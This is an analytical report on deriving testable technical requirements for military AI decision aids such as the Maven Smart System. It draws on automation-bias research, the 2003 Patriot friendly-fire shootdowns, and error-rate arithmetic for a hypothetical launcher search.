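# Technical Requirements for a Trustworthy Military AI Decision Aid

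## Military decision aids and the meaning of trustworthiness

A military decision aid, or decision support system, is software that informs or recommends a decision but leaves a person to make it. It may count the vehicles in a satellite image, flag one of them as a possible target, or propose which aircraft should attack it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) similarly defines these systems as computerized tools whose analyses, recommendations and predictions inform human decision-making. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has activated it, whereas a person must act on a decision aid's output before any force is used.

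Decision support systems date from the 1970s. Early ones relied on complex decision trees that specialists wrote by hand, while current ones learn patterns from large volumes of data, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). Wood and colleagues place these systems in the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop, a model of combat decisions developed by US Air Force colonel John Boyd. The software sorts raw intelligence into a coherent picture, which helps users observe and orient, and then generates and ranks courses of action, which helps them decide. Wood and colleagues also distinguish aids that process intelligence from aids that nominate targets, because a criticism of one often does not apply to the other.

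Military decision aids are subject to few rules because a human makes the decision. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover them. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute this to a presumption that aids preserve human judgment because they only shape the use of force. They think the presumption is wrong, arguing that the software has already structured the choice by the time a person considers it.

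### What the Maven Smart System does

The Maven Smart System is the best documented American example. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The data company Palantir integrates the software. All US combatant commands (the headquarters that direct American operations around the world) now use it, and it has replaced six to ten older systems, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

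*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is the fullest public account of how Maven works. Maven combines data such as drone video, radar, signals intelligence and documents on one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models put a yellow box around each potential target in the imagery, and analysts review and validate the labels. A user can then select a detection and see which aircraft or other weapons are within reach, with the time to strike, distance and fuel each would need. An algorithm proposes and ranks these options. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program. More recently, large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have let users ask questions in plain language, search for patterns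 across thousands of detections and get help drawing up courses of action.

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes six functions of this type of software. The software ingests data into a common knowledge base, generates information to suit each user's role, lets users build their own displays, automates steps that carry out a decision, shares the knowledge base with others, and exchanges data directly with existing military systems. Direct exchange removes slow, error-prone retyping, but it also removes a point at which someone had to look at the entry, so an early mistake can carry through much of the process.

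Maven is known mainly for its speed. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026, US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of Project Maven, says the system could handle about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. Commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now get them within minutes, with detections already marked. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

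Interviewed by Hendrix (2026) for *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson cautioned that the rate of strikes on Iran may not be due to AI, although Central Command credits AI with cutting some steps from days or hours to seconds. The staffing figures compare an exercise with a war. More importantly, all these figures measure throughput, which can be high whatever share of the targets is wrong.

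Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," but the human role can become very small. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, a report by Rozouvan for the defence publisher Janes, describes a configuration in which an operator approves a target and the software makes every other connection between the sensor and the weapon. In one example from a Palantir representative, the software sends the target to an aircraft's fire control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the missile. Such a system still counts as a decision aid because a person decides, but the value of that decision depends on what the person can find out before making it.

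### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and assurance

Nearly everyone agrees that military decision aids should be trustworthy, but there is a good deal of confusion about what that means. Tate (2021) complains that writers on the subject use "trust" for several things at once. The paper, *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, was written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon.

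Trust is a state of mind, a person's willingness to depend on a system. It can rise for reasons unrelated to the system's quality. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicized that the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. As Tate remarks, this was irrelevant to regulators, though it may well have influenced the public.

Trustworthiness is the degree to which a system deserves to have people depend on it for a stated use. Tate's definition has three parts. A system is trustworthy to the extent that:

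1. when people employ it correctly, it dependably does its intended job well;
2. when people employ it correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things;
3. the people who are meant to work with it dependably do employ it correctly.

Doing the job and avoiding harm are separate demands. An aid that finds every tank in an area but also labels some buses as tanks meets the first demand but not the second. Correct use is also required, because a machine can perform well in tests and still be unworkable for the people using it. Tate mentions software for reading medical images that helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments. In clinical practice it raised costs without improving detection rates, and some patients did worse. A self-driving car has the same problem if it needs a bored driver to take sudden, decisive action after hours of inactivity.

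The goal is appropriate reliance, meaning that the user follows the aid when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Accepting every output is not appropriate reliance, even when the aid is very good, because the user also accepts its occasional errors. Switching off a good aid is not appropriate reliance either.

For Tate, a system is assured when the responsible authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorize its use in specified contexts. That confidence usually rests on an assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is trustworthy enough for a stated use. A system may be trustworthy even if no one can show that it is. Tate compares this to early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could support.

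### Automation bias and the pace of recommendations

Most proposals for the safer use of decision aids are human factors measures that act on users or how they work, and these are by now fairly standard. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* recommends that commanders set when, where and in what context staff may use an aid, and that operators train on its limits and, for lethal operations, pass examinations. It also recommends that units renew their certification regularly and that each have a responsible-AI officer who records incidents and mistakes. Other proposals add consistent interface design, enough staff to check the output, a named person accountable for each engagement, and careful human review of every target at every stage. Some of this is under way. The U.S. Army held a week of instruction for future Maven trainers in February 2026, and the official in charge of the training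 plan attributed the hurry to how quickly the system was reaching units.

These measures mainly have to overcome automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two forms. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, who was watching a film, did not step in. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine into a mistake. The British Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 of its branch managers for embezzlement based on a faulty accounting system. People accepted the unlikely idea that hundreds of managers had turned to theft and fraud rather than doubt the software.

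Kahn and colleagues trace the bias to the user's experience and confidence, the system's design, and the organization's rules, and note that time pressure, workload and stress can worsen it. Their Tesla case suggests how hard the bias is to correct from the user's side. The driver in 2016 had ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to make such alerts more prominent, and by April 2024 the federal regulator was investigating the remedy.

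Targeting cells work under heavy workloads and time pressure. Suppose a cell of 20 people works in two shifts, with ten on duty at any hour, and receives 5,000 possible targets a day. Each target would get just under three minutes of one person's time, with no allowance for meals or other duties. This is only a rough estimate, because the real staffing is not public and many detections must be easy to dismiss. It is consistent with the account an Army artillery targeter gave Manson. He began as a sceptic of Maven but came to accept it, and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little sight of why the machine had flagged each target. Practice does not necessarily help. The C4ISRNET opinion piece *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) argues that people cannot concentrate on a job that consists mostly of approving, and that they gradually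 lose the skill they need to supervise. In September 2026, after a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, had cast doubt on AI targeting, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that a human in the loop gives a false sense of security, but argues that the primary risks of military AI come from how people use it and calls it a myth that they reside in the technology. On this view, armed forces are unusually well placed to deal with those risks because they control their users through doctrine and rigorous training.

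This may be right about where the danger arises. It does not follow that the remedy must lie there too, as a little arithmetic shows. If an aid makes *N* recommendations, a share *e* of them wrong, and users catch a share *c* of the wrong ones, then the number of errors that get through is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

In a hypothetical example, an aid makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. If users catch half of the errors, 50 get through, and if haste cuts the catch to a tenth, 90 do. A better aid that is wrong one time in 50 would make 20 errors. People tend to check a reliable machine less, but even if they caught none of those 20, fewer errors would get through than when careful users check the poorer aid. The example leaves out targets that an aid misses altogether. Training and procedure raise *c*, the share of errors that users catch, but a fast flow of recommendations lowers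 it. The share of wrong recommendations depends on the machine and its inputs, so it does not rise when an analyst is tired.

Users would also catch more errors if the aid flagged doubtful recommendations, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that tools to detect AI failures automatically, or to warn operators when an output is more likely to be wrong, are still mostly missing.

### What "inherently trustworthy" can mean

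Tate's definition of trustworthiness includes correct use by the intended people, so no aid can be inherently trustworthy in the literal sense of deserving trust however it is used. Tate also denies outright that designers can build trust into a system. The term does make sense in a more modest reading, in which some properties of an aid hold for any user, given a stated use and stated conditions. A fair test is whether an engineer could measure the property without a user present. Two properties that pass are how often the aid's alerts are correct on a given type of imagery and whether each alert comes with the date and source of the image behind it. Whether the analyst reads the date fails the test because it depends on the user.

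Kahn's own essay contains a good example of such a property. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, the flight computer sets the aircraft's attitude, and the Navy's manual tells pilots not to intervene, because manual correction makes a crash more likely. The computer does this for novices and veterans alike. But this is a single manoeuvre, within limits that engineers understand well, and the computer's success at it doesn't show that it could choose a target.

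The restriction to stated conditions therefore matters a great deal. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. An image classifier that learned to find tanks from winter or European scenes may fail in a desert, and one that learned from sharp images may fail when only blurred ones are available in combat. The software can also change, and evidence about an aid running one model does not automatically hold when it runs another. Anthropic's model Claude was powering Maven's language functions when a dispute over terms of use led the Pentagon in 2026 to order its vendors to remove Claude from their military products. After the order, CSIS still described Claude as the model in use and found it unclear which others might become available on Maven.

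In a hypothetical case, an aid searches imagery of 10,000 vehicles for the 50 that are missile launchers. It marks each vehicle it classes as a launcher, and an analyst decides which marked vehicles to pass on as possible targets. The analyst has no time to study all 10,000 vehicles, so a launcher the aid leaves unmarked will probably go unseen. If the aid marks a truck by mistake, the truck may be attacked.

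## Deriving technical requirements from operational needs

Missing a launcher and wrongly marking a truck as one harm different people. An engineer told only to make the aid "accurate" cannot tell how to trade one error against the other. A requirement sets that trade-off before anyone builds the software. It specifies what a system must do, precisely enough for someone to test. For example, a tester with labelled images can show that an aid fails the requirement "On daylight images from this sensor, at least nine in ten of the aid's marks shall be launchers", whereas "The aid shall be reliable" is too vague to test.

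Getting from an operational need to a requirement of this kind takes five steps:

1. Describe the mission and the decision that the aid informs.
2. List the people who act on the output and the time each of them has.
3. List the ways in which the output can be wrong and the harm that follows from each.
4. Assign to each harm a machine function that prevents it, or reveals it in time.
5. For each function, state a measure, a limit, the conditions under which the limit applies, and a test.

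Steps three and four are a form of hazard analysis, where a hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. The method is easiest to learn by working backward from an accident, because the harm is already known and the analyst only has to find the missing requirement. Two shootdowns of allied aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war are good examples. In both, software misclassified an aircraft and soldiers relied on the result.

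### Working backwards from the Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is the US Army's main system of radars and interceptor missiles for air and missile defence. On 22 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. On 2 April Patriot fire destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the inquiry into the first case. The battery was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the Tornado, which had just begun its descent. The screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading directly at the battery. The Tornado did not reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically.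 The crew had about one minute to decide, and fired. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story, American investigators found that the soldiers had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, so stricter compliance would not have saved the Tornado.

The information in front of the crew was wrong for several reasons. The criteria in Patriot's computer for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power, that produced no warning in the cockpit. The battery could not use Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, as a backup because nobody had loaded its codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it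 had no data link of its own to headquarters and relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

In the MIT thesis *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) turned these findings into requirements. The method comes from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who treats an accident as the result of unenforced constraints, whereas older methods look for a chain of broken parts. McCarthy names three hazards: a friendly aircraft flies within range, nobody identifies it correctly, and the missile system engages it. The first is unavoidable because the aircraft and the battery both have to work in the same airspace. For the other two, McCarthy requires that aircraft identify themselves on request, that the missile system display the identification codes it receives, that there be a backup means of identification, and that operators be able to stop an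 engagement already under way. McCarthy also requires training in identification criteria and rules of engagement.

Some of these requirements are too vague to test, and one would have changed nothing, because displaying the codes a system receives does not help a battery that receives none. But the inquiries contain enough detail to write more precise requirements.

The British board thought that the classification criteria should have fitted the known threat from Iraq. A corresponding requirement might be that, when engineers replay recorded flights of friendly aircraft, including descents into the bases in use, the software shall classify no more than a stated share of them as missiles. As McCarthy acknowledges, narrower criteria may let an unfamiliar missile through, so the requirement needs a companion limit on the share of real missiles that the software fails to recognize.

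Patriot's software counted a missing reply to an IFF query as one characteristic of a hostile missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, reported that in 30 days coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, which is over 4,000 friendly flights for each hostile missile. Suppose that a missile never answers an IFF query and that a friendly aircraft fails to answer one time in 20. Silence then multiplies the odds that a track is a missile by 20, from 1:4,000 to 1:200, so on this evidence alone the track is still 200 times as likely to be a friendly aircraft. The failure rate here is invented, and no battery could have known the ratio of flights to missiles in advance. But the board found that the encrypted form of IFF "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises. A sensible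 requirement would be for the software to weigh a missing reply by the equipment's measured failure rate and to show the crew which means of identification are working.

The senior RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended modifying the Tornado so that every IFF failure triggers the cockpit warning. An engineer can test this requirement on the ground by cutting the power. Procedures for flying with a failed IFF already existed, although the inquiry called the instructions misleading. The crew could follow the procedures only if they knew about the failure.

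A decision aid should also display how long a track has held its classification and the last moment at which the crew can still fire. The Ministry of Defence inquiry concluded that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed if the crew had waited. This display would have shown the crew whether waiting was safe. The requirement is an inference from the inquiry, which did not recommend it.

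Less is public about the F/A-18 shootdown. Hawley (2007), in the US Army Research Laboratory report *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, writes that the system misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries made this error and soldiers also broke launch procedures, but the published summary of the inquiry did not explain the misidentification. If both batteries ran the same software on similar radar data, their agreement added little evidence that the identification was correct. A requirement for a second source should specify one that fails for different reasons.

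Hawley notes that operational tests had shown years earlier that Patriot's software misclassified tracks, and that neither software upgrades nor operator training fully addressed the problem. Nobody was required to keep the software out of service until it met a set limit.

The choice of measure also matters, because a developer could truthfully report very different failure rates for the same system. US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, and two of them hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18%. Measured against 41,000 sorties, the same two losses give a rate of about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board pointed out that some 60 Patriot units in the field had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure could kill someone.

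Better software would not have removed every cause. The British inquiry also blamed approach routes that ignored the positions of the Patriot batteries, and training that neglected false alarms. The American board wanted operators to have more control over a largely automatic system. But at least three of the failures (the broad criteria, the weight given to silence and the missing cockpit warning) were in the machines, and engineers could have written a test for each.

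### Working forwards to the launcher search

In the launcher search nobody has yet come to harm, so the people who write the requirements have to imagine the accident first.

The mission is to find the 50 launchers before they can fire, but the aid informs only the analyst's choice of which marks to pass on. This description leaves open whether a launcher counts if it has no missile or is under a camouflage net, and which sensor took the images, over what terrain and in which season. If nobody specifies these details, the developer will settle them by default. They make up the operational design domain, and every later limit applies only within that domain.

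The requirements also depend on who will use the software and how much time they have. Suppose two analysts have two hours each and need three minutes to examine a mark, so they can examine 80 marks in total. If all 50 launchers are among those 80 marks, at most 30 can be mistakes. This limit follows from workload alone, before considering the harm that false marks do. The officer who receives the analysts' list has less time than they did and sees the image only if the software sends it. The launchers can also drive away during these reviews.

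The output can be wrong in other ways besides missing a launcher or marking a truck. The aid may mark a real launcher from an image taken yesterday, and the strike then hits whatever is there today. It may mark a decoy, which wastes a missile and leaves the real launcher free to fire. It may attach 99% confidence to a guess, so that a hurried analyst skips the check. Haze may prevent it from detecting launchers, so that a district full of them looks the same as an empty one on the analyst's map. Or it may cite "launch rails" as its reason for a mark when the model responded to the vehicle's position beside a forest road. An analyst who sees something like rails would then confirm the mistake.

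For each harm, the aid needs a function that prevents or reveals it. Revealing an error is usually easier, but it works only if someone has time to respond. A warning beside a doubtful mark helps an analyst who has three minutes to check it, but not an officer who sees only a list of coordinates. This step therefore depends heavily on the one about people and time. If nobody downstream can act on a warning, the aid has to prevent the error or withhold the mark. When the aid misses a launcher, there is no mark to attach a warning to, so the best it can do is report the areas it could not search properly.

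A new function can also bring a new hazard. If the aid withholds doubtful marks, they may go unreviewed, and some will be launchers. The British Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), requires project teams to analyse the hazards that AI introduces, including failures in the data. Teams must pass any new hazards back up to the safety process for the whole system, which turns them into further requirements. In the launcher search, one such requirement might be that the software show every withheld mark to a named analyst before the list goes out.

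### Limits, conditions and tests

JSP 936 is also the most useful official text on the last step. It applies to all British defence projects that include AI, although according to its cover note it in many ways describes an ideal end state, since many of the supporting tools are still in development. It requires teams to define performance targets for the operating context and to demonstrate that they are met, with confidence proportionate to the risk of failure. Where AI supplements or replaces existing software, human judgment or both, teams must also consider whether the existing targets are still acceptable.

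A performance target has to specify the operating context. An aid could meet a general target for "vehicle recognition" by doing well on easy images of tanks in the open, so the target for the launcher search has to cover launchers in the stated terrain, seen through the stated sensor. The Ministry of Defence also requires tests at the boundaries of the operational design domain and a demonstration that the software behaves safely outside it. A team might test the aid on images with slightly more cloud than the limit allows, and then on images so cloudy that the only acceptable output is a refusal.

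Confidence in a figure depends on how much evidence supports it. If testers show the aid 300 randomly chosen trucks and it marks none, they can be 95% confident that it would mark fewer than about 1% of such trucks. To show with the same confidence that it would mark fewer than 0.1%, they need about 3,000 trucks, again with no mistakes. The smaller test may be enough for an aid that helps count trucks for a supply estimate, but it should not be enough for one whose marks can lead to a strike.

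The comparison with the existing method is the hardest of the three rules to apply well. JSP 936 suggests that teams may aim for performance that is "Globally At Least Equivalent" to existing targets. Without the aid, the two analysts would get through few of the 10,000 vehicles, so they would miss nearly all the launchers but would also mistake very few trucks for launchers. An aid could easily find more launchers while also misidentifying more trucks. In an overall score, the gain could offset the loss, even though the extra errors could harm the people in the trucks. It seems better to compare each kind of error separately.

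The directive suggests that a team may be able to argue that AI poses no greater risk than the human decisions it replaces. But an aid that matches the analysts' accuracy and lets them handle five times as many targets will produce five times as many mistakes. A requirement should therefore limit errors per operation as well as per target.

In conventional software, engineers can trace a requirement to the code that fulfils it and back. The Ministry of Defence notes that with machine learning this trace often breaks off before the detailed design. For example, no line of code contains the rule "do not mark fuel trucks". The directive therefore makes the data part of the requirement, and developers must show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent. The training images for the launcher search would have to include fuel trucks, mobile cranes and other long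 vehicles. They might also need a larger share of launchers than the one in 200 found in the field, so that the model learns to recognize them, but the test images should keep the true proportion.

The five steps give the following requirements for the launcher search. Each still needs a number, which depends on the harm a commander is prepared to risk.

| Need | Property | Measure | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
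| Launchers come to the analysts' attention | Reliability | Share of launchers that the aid marks | Run the aid on labelled images that its developers have never seen |
| Trucks stay off the target list | Reliability | Precision: share of marks that are launchers | Use the true ratio of launchers to other vehicles, and include look-alikes |
| Analysts spend their time on the doubtful marks | Calibration and abstention | Gap between stated confidence and the share of marks that are right | Group marks by stated confidence and count the correct ones |
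| Someone notices when the aid stops working properly | Runtime monitor | Share of faults that set off a warning, and the delay | Feed in haze, missing images and a faulty sensor |
| The strike goes where the launcher is now | Provenance | Share of marks with the correct time and source of the image | Compare marks with the sensor's own records |
| Decoys and altered images do not pass as launchers | Robustness | Share of decoys that the aid marks | Have a hostile team build decoys and alter images |
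| Analysts can check the reason for a mark | Faithful explanation | Share of marks that change when the cited feature is gone | Mask the cited feature and run the aid again |

### Starting from a list of properties

Many organizations instead begin with a list of properties that any good system should have and consider the mission later. This is appealing because one list can serve many projects.

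The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) includes an annex with more than 40 such properties. Its working group drew heavily on engineering standards, including guidance from Europe's aviation safety regulator and international standards for AI terminology and information security. Most entries have a reference, a definition and a field for metrics. The metrics field reads "None" for 15 of them, including predictability, observability (how well a system's internal state can be inferred from its outputs), usability, and all five entries under "Safety Properties". Two of those five, certification and national sovereignty, would not ordinarily be considered safety properties.

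Some of the metrics that the working group does name are really advice. Under traceability, for example, it lists "implement human oversight". The entry on reliability is much better. There the group calls for separate tests on data like the training data, on somewhat different data, and on hostile inputs, along with checks on whether the system recognizes unfamiliar data and estimates its own confidence well. The group took these tests and checks from the CSET article *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*.

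Even a sound metric can mislead when nobody has tied it to a mission. For "model correctness" the annex recommends measuring accuracy, the share of all classifications that are right. In the launcher search, an aid that never marks anything is right about 9,950 vehicles out of 10,000. Its accuracy is 99.5%, and it finds no launchers. The working group knows of this problem, and in its entry on data balance it recommends the F1 score for such cases:

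F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where recall is the share of launchers that the aid marks. But F1 treats precision and recall as equally important. Imagine an aid that marks 45 of the 50 launchers along with 45 other vehicles. Its recall is 90%, its precision 50% and its F1 score 0.64. An aid that marks only 25 launchers, along with about three other vehicles, has these two percentages the other way round and gets the same score. One puts 45 wrong vehicles in front of the analysts and the other three. No general list can settle which is preferable, because the answer depends on what a launcher can do and who is in the trucks.

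In 2019, a group supported by the US intelligence and homeland security departments developed the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST) from the nine tradecraft standards that American intelligence agencies use to judge written reports. The standards are sourcing, uncertainty, the distinction between data and derived results, analysis of alternatives, relevance to the customer, logical argument, consistency, accuracy and visualization. A user rates a system from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) on each standard, for a total between 9 and 36. MAST is a promising starting point for decision aids because the standards concern what a reader needs to judge a claim.

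In *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023) tested MAST with 177 experts. They built two simulated aids, each with one version designed to score high on the nine criteria and another designed to score low. Of the experts, 152 were airport security officers. They used Facewise, which compares a photo on an identity document with a live photo and recommends "same" or "different". The high-scoring version also displayed a confidence figure, details of the training data and checks on the document. The other 25 were intelligence analysts, who used READIT, a tool that summarizes and groups news reports, to uncover a fictional terrorist plot. After exclusions and dropouts, 146 officers and 23 analysts remained.

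The ratings came out largely as planned. Facewise averaged 26.5 points in its high version and 21.0 in its low version, while READIT averaged 27.8 and 19.9 respectively. People who gave an aid a high MAST rating also tended to say they trusted it. But the difference in trust between the versions was less clear. With Facewise, trust was significantly higher for the high version on one standard questionnaire (4.62 against 4.18) but not on another. With READIT, the difference was significant only on the part of one questionnaire about the system's purpose.

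Performance hardly differed between the high and low versions. Officers with the high version of Facewise judged 77% of the pairs correctly, and those with the low version 75%, a difference that could be due to chance. The officers with the high version also took two seconds longer per decision. Analysts with the low version of READIT wrote slightly better reports, but that difference could also be due to chance. With only 23 analysts, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

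Both versions of Facewise used the same face-matching algorithm, which was right about 60% of the time on the difficult half of the pairs and over 95% of the time on the easy half, or roughly 78% overall. The officers did about as well with either version as the algorithm would have done alone. Yet the additional information in the high version led them to rate it significantly better on accuracy, at 2.82 against 2.42.

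Salehi and colleagues conclude that MAST can help designers build systems that people will trust, but note that high ratings do not necessarily bring better performance. They did not test whether people trusted the aid more when it was right. For a military decision aid, that question matters more than whether people trust it, because unwarranted trust makes automation bias worse. The problem is mostly how MAST scores its criteria. Facewise could earn points for uncertainty by showing a percentage, whether or not the percentage matched the share of pairs it got right. The nine standards would make a good checklist for the third step of the derivation, identifying how an output can mislead, but each needs a measure that does not depend on the user's impression before it can serve as a requirement.

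### How the US military sets requirements for software

Until recently, a council of senior officers reviewed the American armed services' requirements documents for major systems through a central process called the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System. In August 2025 the Pentagon ordered the process closed and left most validation of requirements to the services.

The Pentagon now directs programmes to use the Software Acquisition Pathway when software is the main part of a capability. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) describes the pathway's planning and execution phases. During planning, the programme office writes a strategy for what the software should do and an assessment of its value to users, which replace a fixed list of requirements. It also writes plans for testing, cybersecurity and support. During execution,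 developers release a basic version early and improve it in short cycles with users' help.

One advantage of short release cycles is that users discover kinds of errors that nobody anticipated, and the next release can include requirements to prevent them. The risk is that teams will also adjust the limits on errors from one release to the next. A team that has promised a new version by the end of the month will find it easier to relax a limit than to miss the date.

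Lugo and Davis examined whether the official guidance would help a programme office buy a hypothetical targeting aid that combines images, radar and intercepted signals into recommendations for a human operator. For comparison, they took a conventional flight-planning program through the same steps. They read the policies in force in November 2025 and judged whether each gave explicit, partial or no support for the decisions the office has to make. The guidance gave good support on cybersecurity and modular software development. It gave little or no support on controlling training data, tracing model versions, deciding what should trigger retraining and responding to performance drift. For instance, it covers data protection and ownership in general terms but sets no programme-level requirements for label quality or for provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from, when, and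 how anyone changed it. Supplementary documents fill some of the gaps, but they lie outside the instructions that programme offices work from.

These are two researchers' judgments of written policy, and a capable office may do better than its instructions require. Lugo and Davis recommend a separate branch of the pathway for AI. Until one exists, offices must interpret scattered guidance themselves, and two offices buying similar launcher-search aids could set quite different rules for when a drop in performance requires retraining.

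## Reliability: setting error rates and holding them across conditions

An aid is reliable if it repeatedly performs within stated error limits inside its operational design domain. In the launcher search, these limits have to be much tighter than most people would guess because launchers are rare.

### Error rates when targets are rare

Three measures describe how well the aid separates launchers from other vehicles. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of launchers that it marks. The false-positive rate is the share of other vehicles that it marks by mistake. Precision is the share of its marks that are launchers.

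Suppose the aid has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It marks about 47 of the 50 launchers and about 100 of the 9,950 other vehicles. Its precision is therefore about 32%, which means that roughly two of every three marks are false alarms.

Accuracy hides this completely. It comes to 99.0%, slightly less than the 99.5% of an aid that never marks anything.

The general formula is

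precision = (*s* × *p*) / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)),

where *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false-positive rate and *p* the share of launchers among all vehicles. The last term is known as the base rate, and the developer has no control over it. To reach 90% precision at the same sensitivity, the aid can make only about five false marks, which means a false-positive rate of about 0.05%. That is a twentieth of the original rate.

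The base rate also changes during a campaign. If strikes destroy 40 of the 50 launchers, the better aid will mark nine or ten of the remaining launchers and the same five trucks, so its precision falls from 90% to about 66% even though the software hasn't changed. For the aid with the 1% rate, precision falls to 9%. A precision requirement therefore has to specify the ratio of launchers to other vehicles, and a commander needs to know that each mark is less likely to be correct as launchers are destroyed.

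Limited staff time is another reason to limit false marks. The two analysts have four hours between them, enough to examine 80 marks. The first aid's 147 marks would take them more than seven hours. If they examine marks in random order until time runs out, they will see about 26 launchers and lose most of the benefit of 95% sensitivity. If they try to cover every mark, they will have 98 seconds for each. An aid with 90% precision produces about 53 marks, which take about two hours and 40 minutes to examine and leave time for a second look at the doubtful ones.

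If workload were the only concern, a false-positive rate of about 0.33% would be acceptable, since the aid would mark 47 launchers and 33 trucks, or 80 objects in total. But a commander who worries about the people inside the trucks may find 33 wrongly marked trucks far too many. When two needs lead to different limits, the requirement should use the stricter one.

To meet the stricter limit, a developer usually needs a better model, better images or a second source of evidence. Most image classifiers give each vehicle a score, and the aid marks every vehicle above some threshold. Raising the threshold removes false marks, but it also makes the aid miss launchers that are partly hidden or poorly lit. If a second check with the same error rates examines the 147 marks, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, about 45 launchers and one truck remain. But if half of the false marks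 are mobile cranes that both checks mistake for launchers, about 50 false marks remain, and precision is only 47%.

The error rate also depends on what the tester counts. Katrina Manson told Hendrix that Project Maven's first algorithms in Somalia assessed every frame of drone video separately, so detections flickered on and off. The algorithms also picked up everything, and the analysts soon stopped using them. At 30 frames a second, a false-positive rate of 1% per frame would mislabel a single truck as a launcher about once every three seconds. The analyst would find the screen unusable even if the developer had reported the 1% honestly. The limit should apply to what the analyst sees, which in the launcher search is one decision per vehicle per search.

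### Maven's accuracy outside the desert

The published figures for Maven are the best public evidence of how a fielded military aid behaves when conditions change, but most are old and none separates missed objects from false detections.

The earliest figures come from Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), a report on the first trial with a small ScanEagle drone in the Middle East. A few days into the trial, the software identified people, cars and types of building correctly about 60% of the time. Just over a week after it started work, and after a handful of updates, it was correct around 80% of the time.

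This improvement did not carry over to other environments. Manson told The Wire China that even once the algorithms were good enough in desert conditions, their accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was largely green. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's history of Maven, gives a baseline success rate of 70% in Afghanistan. In Ukraine, the algorithms failed to recognize objects in snow. They also could not tell which tanks had lost their turrets, so they were useless for assessing battle damage. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30% and recovered only after the Maven team collected new satellite images and the vendors retrained the algorithms.

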